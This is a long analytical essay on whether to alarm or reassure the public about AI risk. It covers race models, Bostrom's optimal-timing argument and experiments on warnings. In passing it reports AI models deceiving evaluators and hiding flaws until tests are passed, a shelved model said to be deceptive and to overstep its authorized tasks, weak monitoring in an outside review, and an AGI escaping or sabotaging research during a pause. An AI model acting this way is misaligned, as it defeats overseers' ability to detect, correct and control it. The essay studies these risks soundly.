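The speech, the plan and the order did not argue for calm on safety grounds, either by claiming that a year of safety work would be worth more later or that frightened voters would produce dangerous laws. The plan came closest when it blamed distrust of AI for slow adoption in fields such as health care, and called for a "try-first" culture. That is a reason to reassure people, but only to get them to use AI. The same passage also blamed a lack of clear standards for managing risk, which suggests that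 some rules would speed up adoption.

Rivalry with China can be turned into a safety argument, because the world may be safer with American companies ahead if Chinese developers would be less careful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence leads to disaster, countered in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The United States could therefore regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. How well this would work depends on how quickly Chinese companies could learn to advance on their own.

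American policy in 2025 thus provided most of what the low-alarm strategy requires, though for other reasons. It is an imperfect test of the strategy because the government did little to ensure that the time was used for safety, and company leaders and researchers kept warning the public.

### The case that fear makes society more fragile

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a more careful argument for less alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies have to build products from it, and people and organizations have to rearrange their work around those products. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow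 pace will leave time to notice problems and fix them, and that people will keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

Like Huang, they can reassure people by saying what they believe, without asking anyone to hide a danger. Part of their argument is about the policies that fear produces, so it should interest even people who find AI frightening.

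People who expect a catastrophe tend to want *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licenses, limits on training and bans on releasing models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these measures concentrate power in a few companies and governments. The limits also become harder to enforce each year as training a given model gets cheaper, so governments would have to watch more and more people. Defenders such as software security researchers would lose access to tools they need.

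Concentration also creates single points of failure. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI, and any model has a 5% chance each year of a serious hidden flaw. On average, five hospitals a year will have a flawed model, whether they all use the same one or split evenly among ten. But the chance that all 100 fail together is 5% with a single model and practically zero with ten independent ones. With ten, hospitals that still work can also take patients from those that don't.

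Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build *resilience*, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. A person who uses AI to help design a virus still needs a laboratory and materials, so governments can place defenses at those points. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These proposals go well beyond leaving AI companies alone, and Trump's suspicion of disclosure laws is hard to reconcile with them.

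This argument is more persuasive if the worst failures are survivable. Resilience works well against a flawed hospital model or a wave of fraud, because people can learn from each case. It offers less protection against an AI that is better than the people defending against it at every relevant task and has no reason to reveal itself early. Alarm also doesn't have to lead to nonproliferation. SB 53 came out of the same worries as the vetoed bill, and much of it consists of the kind of transparency measures that Narayanan and Kapoor support.

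Their claim about slow adoption has held up better than many critics expected. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence within two or three years, yet he told Reed (2026) that there was a "massive product overhang", meaning that society was far from making full use of the models it already had. AI companies are the exception, since their agents already do a growing share of their research. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, does not slow these companies down. Kokotajlo complained to Rodriguez and Cox that the companies were automating their own jobs first instead of saving them for last.

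### Racing to the precipice

People who reject the low-alarm strategy think that fast, lightly regulated competition is the main danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this danger, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

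The teams also have the same level of *enmity*, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. It is 0 if they don't care who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that by cutting its safety to 0.7, for a score of −0.1. A answers by cutting its safety to 0.85, B cuts again, and so on. The cutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.2. A's score is then 0.6, which B could match only by taking no precautions, and B has nothing to gain from certain disaster. So the more capable team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster, although both teams understand the danger perfectly.

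In general, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner has a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the winner can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and his colleagues also calculated the average risk when luck determines each team's capability. Their formulas give the following results if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

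| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Throughout the table, disaster is more likely when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues did find exceptions when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The number of teams is hard to control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably too small to matter, but cheaper computing could change that.

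Surprisingly, knowing where teams stand in the race can be harmful. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would let it win, so it has less reason to take the risk. Once capabilities are public, a close rival forces the leader to cut safety almost to nothing.

The information in the model is about who is ahead. Every team already knows how dangerous AI is, so this result doesn't support a low-alarm strategy of staying silent about the danger. The case of complete ignorance is also unrealistic now that companies publish benchmark scores. A company today knows roughly how strong it is, so the more useful comparison is between the last two columns, where openness makes no difference at high enmity and helps at moderate enmity. If capability mattered more than it does in the table, openness could be harmful again.

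Newer models also give reason to doubt that secrecy makes AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other is cheating. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so there is no agreement for secrecy to undermine.

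### What rules and fear would do to the race

The 2013 model doesn't include a government, but one is easy to add to the example. Suppose a law forbids either team from going below a safety level of 0.7. B can then cut its safety no further than 0.7, so A can stay at 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster drops from 80% to 10%. Most of the benefit comes from restraining the team that is behind, which lets the leader be careful.

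If the law binds only A, B can win by keeping its safety just below 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, which is still lower than without the law. But A regards B's success as no better than a disaster, so A's chance of a good outcome falls from 20% to zero. This is close to how American officials reasoned about China. They could accept everything in the model and still oppose a law that binds only American companies, if they thought a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a disaster.

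Companies might also reduce the pressure themselves. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. This makes losing the race less bad for a firm, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If firms pledged half the prize to causes that they all valued as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would act like 0.5, and the risk in the example would fall from 80% to 60%. In the model, firms are more willing to make the pledge when the race is more dangerous. They would still have to trust an extraordinarily powerful winner to keep its promise.

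All these results assume that people respond to danger as the mathematical models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this assumption by pairing human participants and having them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. But each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

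The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was what the other player had just done. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in reply. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

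If AI companies behave the same way, frightening their executives may do little while the race continues. Warnings would have to reach people who can change the rules for everyone, such as legislators and voters. However, the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if one careless winner could kill everyone. Its unplanned findings also need to be replicated.

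Public alarm could make the race safer by leading to rules that bind every team, or by persuading rivals to merge their projects. It could also make the race more dangerous by increasing hostility, if each country comes to see the other's success as the catastrophe, or by drawing in new teams, as the early warnings did. Public reassurance removes some of these dangers but does nothing about the race already under way.

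### Less time, and failures that don't show

A faster race also leaves fewer years for safety work. In the value-of-time argument, the years near the danger are the most valuable, but they are useful only if researchers have enough of them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months would probably not be enough. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart training with a different design. Four stops of six months each would add two years, a delay no company in a close race would accept alone. He also expects safety work to take extra time and computing power at every stage.

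Supporters of speed answer, as Belrose did in 2023, that people make complicated systems safe through trial and error. But this works only if people can see the errors, and a capable AI with bad aims might hide them until it no longer had to. Kokotajlo considers this quite plausible. Passing a test would then be weak evidence of safety, because a deceptive model would pass too.

Irving gave Reed an example of how good behavior can fail to carry over to new situations even without deception. Around 2022, he and his colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. The researchers could see the problem and fix it. Irving worries about the same kind of failure when models surpass human ability, because all the available evidence comes from models below that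 level. He also said that if an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but a bad enough alignment failure may leave nobody able to try again.

He says the leading companies all plan to train models to have good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this might work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will.

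Outsiders could find some of the failures that a company misses or prefers not to mention. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, partly so that other researchers can spot unsafe practices. But publishing a method helps rivals, so competition discourages it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing promotes secrecy and so makes public debate about the risks harder. Public calm probably adds to the secrecy, because a company has less reason to disclose its practices when its customers and legislators aren't asking about them.

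### Is safety work keeping pace?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which had also measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

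A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for low risk matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model wants to do something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it can, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable of it and nothing else improves, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times higher. A risk that is low only because models are weak will rise as they get stronger, and every company in the race is working to make them stronger.

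METR's review is also evidence that outside checks are useful. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would have been too reassured. But Anthropic chose to give METR that access, and a less open company could have refused.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI's methods had therefore failed to make the model behave well enough, but the company found the problem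 in testing, before the public got the model.

Supporters of light rules can fairly point out that OpenAI gave up a valuable product when no new federal law forced it to. OpenAI also paused some of its training that autumn, and Anthropic opened itself to a critical review. Companies have their own reasons to be careful, since an agent that deceives its owner is a bad product and a scandal would be expensive. People who work on a model may also understand its faults better than any regulator.

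This reply shows that companies will sometimes restrain themselves, but they did so while their own leaders were publicly warning about AI and governments were paying close attention. Their restraint is therefore poor evidence for what companies would do if everyone were calm. SB 53 had also been in force since January, so they weren't acting without any law, though nothing suggests that it caused OpenAI's decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving one version delayed the company by a matter of weeks. Nobody yet knows whether a company would accept a year's delay with a rival close behind.

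Self-restraint also works only if every leading company practices it. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all five would do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Their decisions aren't really independent, though, and they could make an agreement. Irving thinks fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could slow AI down considerably if they agreed. But he told Reed that none of the company heads wanted to hear that argument.

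### Soares's case for bluntness

If company leaders won't agree to slow down and the government doesn't want to make them, the remaining hope is to persuade more people of the danger. In June 2025, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urged people to say what they actually believe about AI, loudly and often, even if they work in policy and have learned to be discreet.

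His main argument was that people notice whether a speaker seems ashamed of a belief. An adviser who mentions extinction apologetically, or hides it behind a more respectable worry, teaches the listener that worrying about it is embarrassing. This has much the same effect as the calm actors in the smoke experiment. Someone who states the risk plainly, as a serious problem that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies also worry about, is more likely to get a serious answer.

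Soares offered his own experience as evidence. He and Yudkowsky had just finished *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had sent copies to prominent people. The response was warmer than he had expected, including from former national security officials who hadn't been known for worrying about AI. This shows that some serious people will listen to an extreme claim, but not how common they are, because people who disliked the book had little reason to write back and none to endorse it.

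Bluntness also has a practical advantage. An adviser who believes that AI may kill everyone, but argues for a reporting rule only because it would reduce fraud, gives the official no reason to do more than reduce fraud. The adviser also risks losing the official's trust by hiding the real concern.

Some people who share Soares's fears still object to his advice, and many of them are much less certain than he is. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% would be dishonest if she spoke as though disaster were almost guaranteed, and listeners learn less from a field where everyone sounds equally sure. Soares asked people to state their own beliefs, so this objection applies more to copying his tone than to following his advice. But people easily pick up each other's tone, and a movement that admires courage may start to see those who express doubt as cowards.

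Others share Bostrom's earlier worry about making enemies of the people who build AI. The public could ask doctors whether smoking was dangerous, and doctors didn't work for tobacco companies, but many of the experts it would ask about AI work for AI companies or used to. If campaigners call developers evil, developers may stop supporting the warnings, and the public may side with the developers. Supporters of blunt speech reply that most of the public is already uneasy about AI, and that each worried person mistakenly feels alone. In that case, blunt speech would help even if it changed nobody's mind, because worried people would learn how many others agree with them.

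Mowshowitz had worried in 2023 that an alarmed public might ask for the wrong things, and Soares's advice also does nothing to prevent that. A speaker who wants a particular outcome has to state the remedy as plainly as the danger. Even people who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about what governments should do.

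## Early 2026: Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book helped persuade many people that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In early 2026, he proposed that it might still be worth building fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated that people alive today would often live longer on average if someone built it fairly soon, even at a considerable risk of killing them all. The argument reached economists in February through a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which reprinted the abstract.

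Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient can delay a risky operation in the hope of getting a better surgeon, but may die of the disease first. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease, and superintelligence might be able to cure both. He thinks people who compare building it to Russian roulette overlook that everyone will eventually die if it isn't built.

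Bostrom limits the argument to a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view would also count everyone who might be born later, which would make extinction a far greater loss. He took that view in much of his earlier work, but here he leaves it for a future paper. He also writes that the analysis doesn't imply any policy by itself, because nobody controls when superintelligence is built and attempts to change the date have other effects.

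The paper is relevant to the dispute about alarm because it argues for moving fast at first and pausing late, and lists ways campaigning for a pause could do harm. It doesn't recommend reassuring the public.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

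If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The general rule is to launch if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m* is the yearly chance of dying and *q* is the quality of life, before (0) and after (1) a successful launch. Here *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400, and the two qualities are equal.

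The 97% depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to answer people who claim that any substantial risk from AI must shorten the average life.

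A commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", since the simple rule measures only average life expectancy. It doesn't account for how evenly the gains are shared, or for the fact that most people prefer a few fairly certain years to a small chance of a great many.

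### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula then gives these results:

| Years until launch | Risk at launch | People alive today who die before launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
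| 0 | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 875 years |
| 9.4 | 19% | 21% | 910 years |
| 20 | 6% | 39% | 813 years |
| 40 | 0.7% | 63% | 537 years |

The best wait is 9.4 years. At the start, one more year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about 5 percentage points. It costs a person alive today about 1.25 points, which is a 2.5% chance of dying that year times the 50% chance that a launch would have worked. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and dying before the launch means missing something more likely to succeed. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches

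(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

where *k* is the steady rate at which the risk falls. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105, because *k* = −ln(1 − 0.1). The stopping point is therefore 0.0243 / 0.130, or 18.6%.

Slower safety progress can make the best launch date earlier. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching is best once the risk is down to 69%, so a person facing a 50% risk should launch immediately. If it removes half the risk each year, the same person should wait 3.9 years, when the risk will be about 3%. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk, because waiting would not reduce the risk. Someone whose only goal was to avoid catastrophe would never launch in that case, but the goal in the model is to maximize the years that living people can expect to live.

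Bostrom then makes the people in the model more realistic. If they care 3% less about each year further in the future, the best wait in the worked case grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Adding *risk aversion*, which here means that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, raises it to 8.4 years, when launching carries a risk of about 21%.

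Discounting has a large effect on the first rule. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and an ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times, and the highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, falls from 97% to 44%. The waiting time changes less because people can still launch later, once the risk is lower.

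### Fast first, then a late pause

In the model so far, safety improves at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks it will improve unevenly, and he divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists and is technically ready for use. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can study the actual system, run it in confined conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

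In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. Pausing before launch therefore removes almost half the risk in the first 16 months and less than a quarter of the remainder in the following five years. If the risk of launching today is 50%, the best pause is about 16 months.

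Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward as well. In this scenario the model would have AGI arrive immediately and then pause for the same 16 months. His summary of the strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His formulas give the following risks at launch:

| | AGI arrives in five years | AGI arrives now |
|---|---|---|
| 16-month pause | 20% | 26% |
| No pause | 39% | 50% |

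Hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe in both rows, but it still gives the better result in the model because fewer people die of ordinary causes before the launch. With the pause, a person alive today has about a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch if AGI comes now, and about 68% if it comes in five years.

This case for speed differs from the one that Altman and others made in 2023, when they hoped that moving fast early would make AI safer. Bostrom's model does include their belief that late safety work is worth more, since the risk falls over twenty times faster in the first months of the pause than in the years before it. But hurrying through Phase 1 doesn't lengthen Phase 2. The time for that more valuable work comes entirely from the decision to pause, and anyone who hurries and then fails to pause ends up in the worst cell of the table. The model therefore doesn't support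 a low-alarm strategist who wants speed for the sake of safety.

Even within the model, hurrying is not always best. If the initial risk in the same scenario is 80%, the best launch date is about two years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how risky the AGI is, but developers can test it repeatedly. A dangerous system is more likely to fail each test, and the decision-maker keeps waiting while the failures continue. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

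However, Bostrom assumes the size of the burst. He chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody can measure them before AGI exists. He also treats the danger as starting at launch, though he acknowledges that real deployment would be more gradual. AI companies already use their models for real work internally before releasing them. An AGI capable of escaping or sabotaging research could do so during the pause, while people were studying it.

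### How the push for a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or an effort to bring one about, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Five of these harms can occur even if there is never a pause.

| Kind of harm | How it could happen | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rules | The campaign leads to paperwork that slows useful products and leaves the real risks alone | The push |
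| Early rules | A pause comes too soon, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause later | A pause |
| Displacement | Work goes underground or moves to less careful developers and less cooperative countries | A pause |
| Military work | An exemption for national security moves AI out of civilian hands and away from public oversight | A pause |
| Rivalry | The campaign draws governments' attention to how important AI is, and they compete harder | The push |
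| Broken agreements | Countries cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating | A pause |
| Discredited warnings | Nobody heeds the call, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening | The push |
| Radicalization | Some campaigners turn violent, and attitudes harden until careful policy is impossible | The push |
| Industry backlash | Companies close ranks, play down the risk and sideline safety researchers | The push |
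| Hard times | The economy shrinks, and people fight over what they have | A pause |
| Longer exposure | Existing AI and other threats stay dangerous for longer, without better AI to counter them | A pause |
| Tyranny | Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause | A pause |
| Overhang | Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A pause |
| Permanent ban | A temporary halt never ends | A pause |

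The harms that come from the push are the most directly relevant to whether to keep the public calm, but not all of them require public alarm. A few scientists could intensify rivalry by privately telling a president that AI would decide the next war. Radicalization depends most on how frightened people are, and whether warnings are discredited depends on how publicly experts gave them.

Bostrom also links alarm to another of the harms, a permanent ban. He writes that a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence. He had warned of this overshoot in 2023, and it is the paper's clearest reason to prefer "slow and calm" to "slow and alarmed". But if a lasting halt is as hard to maintain as *Bostrom Goes Unheard* suggests, a permanent ban is one of the less likely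 dangers on the list, and alarm would mostly lead to temporary bans.

He concedes that a failed campaign could do some good. It might bring more money to safety research, which politicians and donors could support as a milder alternative to a pause, or it might get the world to prepare more seriously. He still considers the possible harms numerous and "quite plausible".

One commenter called most of the list straw men. They argued that a pause that drives work underground or leaves chip development alone has failed, and that the possibility of failure doesn't make acceleration safer. A real pause, in their view, would cover chips and algorithms and last until people agreed it was safe to continue. They also noted that governments control nuclear and chemical weapons without having created a global tyranny, and that companies were already playing down the risks.

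This reply is strongest against the idea that hurrying is the safe alternative. It is weaker as a defense of campaigning because, as Belrose argued in 2023, campaigners are responsible for the pause they are likely to get. Neither side estimated how likely the harms are. The comparison is also uneven, since Bostrom lists fourteen ways caution could go wrong but combines nearly everything that could go wrong with haste into a single number, the risk at launch.

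### People who don't exist yet

Much of the criticism concerned whom the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom called the acceleration of AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and objected particularly to Bostrom's disclaimers. He called the statement that the paper adopts only one moral perspective a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom put forward a reckless conclusion and, if anyone objects, say he was merely exploring an assumption. Haggstrom thought Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish now and what he left for a future that might never come.

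In the comments, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint. He expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbor slogan as general support for speeding up, and to forget the assumptions behind them. Bostrom agreed this was plausible. He said he had no talent for staying "on message", and suspected that trying much harder to do so would destroy whatever value his work had.

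That answer is consistent with his 2014 objection to second-guessing, which Haggstrom shared at the time. Haggstrom's 2026 criticism is partly about how others will react. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he was especially afraid that it would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. By September, though, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

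Bostrom also told Kulveit that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He saw it as one of the views in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where several moral theories each get some of the seats. He thought it made sense to work out separately what each theory implies.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, didn't think this one deserved the attention. He argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom answered that real governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now. Habryka granted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified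 if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

The best wait in the model is much longer if people care even a little about future generations. Another commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average. The commenter called the method crude, but it reproduced Bostrom's original results, apart from one misprinted figure in his table.

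A fully impersonal view changes the answer even more. On this view, humanity's survival is what matters, so the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of that each year. Using this figure in Bostrom's stopping rule instead of the 2.5% chance that an individual dies, and setting *m*₁ to zero, gives a stopping point of about 0.9%. In the worked case, humanity would wait 38 years instead of nine. An earlier model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), gave a result of similar size. Binder took humanity's long-run perspective and was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble. Binder also expected selfish actors to accept much more risk.

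Even among people alive today, many may not share the goal that Bostrom gives them. Haggstrom suspects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. Kulveit noted that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives in his paper, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

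Other readers wanted the model to include more possible outcomes. Whoever controls a superintelligence might force everyone else into permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, or might reserve the longest lives for the rich. Medicine might also defeat aging without AGI. Bostrom agreed that such a medical breakthrough would justify a slower pace. In the five-year scenario, if ordinary death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old by the time AGI arrived, the best pause would grow from 16 months to more than six years. One commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though the answer depends heavily on it.

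### Who would hold the pause, and who would ask for it

The strategy depends on somebody stopping just when AGI is ready and every competitor wants to use it. One reader compared this to driving at full speed toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new law, and it ends automatically when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he admits that leads are now only a few months long. In the five-year scenario, a three-month pause would lower the risk at launch from 39% to 29%, while the full 16 months would lower it to 20%. Even a short lead would therefore be well worth using if the burst of safety progress is as large as he assumes.

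A longer pause would probably require government action. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. This would be much harder than a company delaying its own product, because a president would have to halt the country's most valuable industry for perhaps a year, just after it had achieved what it had promised.

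A calm public might not support the late pause, because people who had heard for years that there was little to fear would mainly see it as a delay to their cures. The forum summary *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* predicts a period when AI produces very promising medical results and people start to demand that companies hurry toward superintelligence for the sake of their health. It adds that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them an extra reason to rush. This fits Bostrom's own finding that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

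A supporter of low alarm could answer that officials can arrange the pause without much public support, as they do with many technical matters. This is more believable for a three-month delay at one company than for a year-long halt in two countries. Officials would also find it hard to alarm the public at short notice after years of reassurance, because people would wonder what had changed and why nobody had told them sooner.

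Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he found it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions the subject. When Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, that an analysis of the risks is useful whoever decides, and that the actual decision probably won't come from an ideal process. But a patient needs to hear the odds before agreeing to an operation. If companies and governments had kept people calm by understating the danger, a majority might well agree to superintelligence without knowing what they were risking.

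## 2023 to 2026: what experiments and polls show about warnings

Sarah Shoker complains that talk of extinction crowds out the harms AI already does. This is partly a claim about how readers react, and experiments can test that part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

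The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. People were already more worried about present harms, and the headlines didn't consistently reduce that worry. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that result was borderline once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to make three or four look significant at the usual 5% level.

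Reading five headlines in one sitting is weak exposure compared with months of news, and paid survey takers may not react like everyone else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, adds that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Still, the experiments weaken one reason for wanting less alarm and suggest that a single round of warnings changes beliefs only a little.

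### What moves people to act

Alarm also includes wanting action. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 survey of Americans, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This is only a correlation, and people who already dislike AI companies may be more willing to believe their products are dangerous.

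In March 2026, the British group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms. The researchers measured how willing participants were to act on each harm. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post adds that PauseAI's biggest protest to date, in London that February, drew about 300 people.

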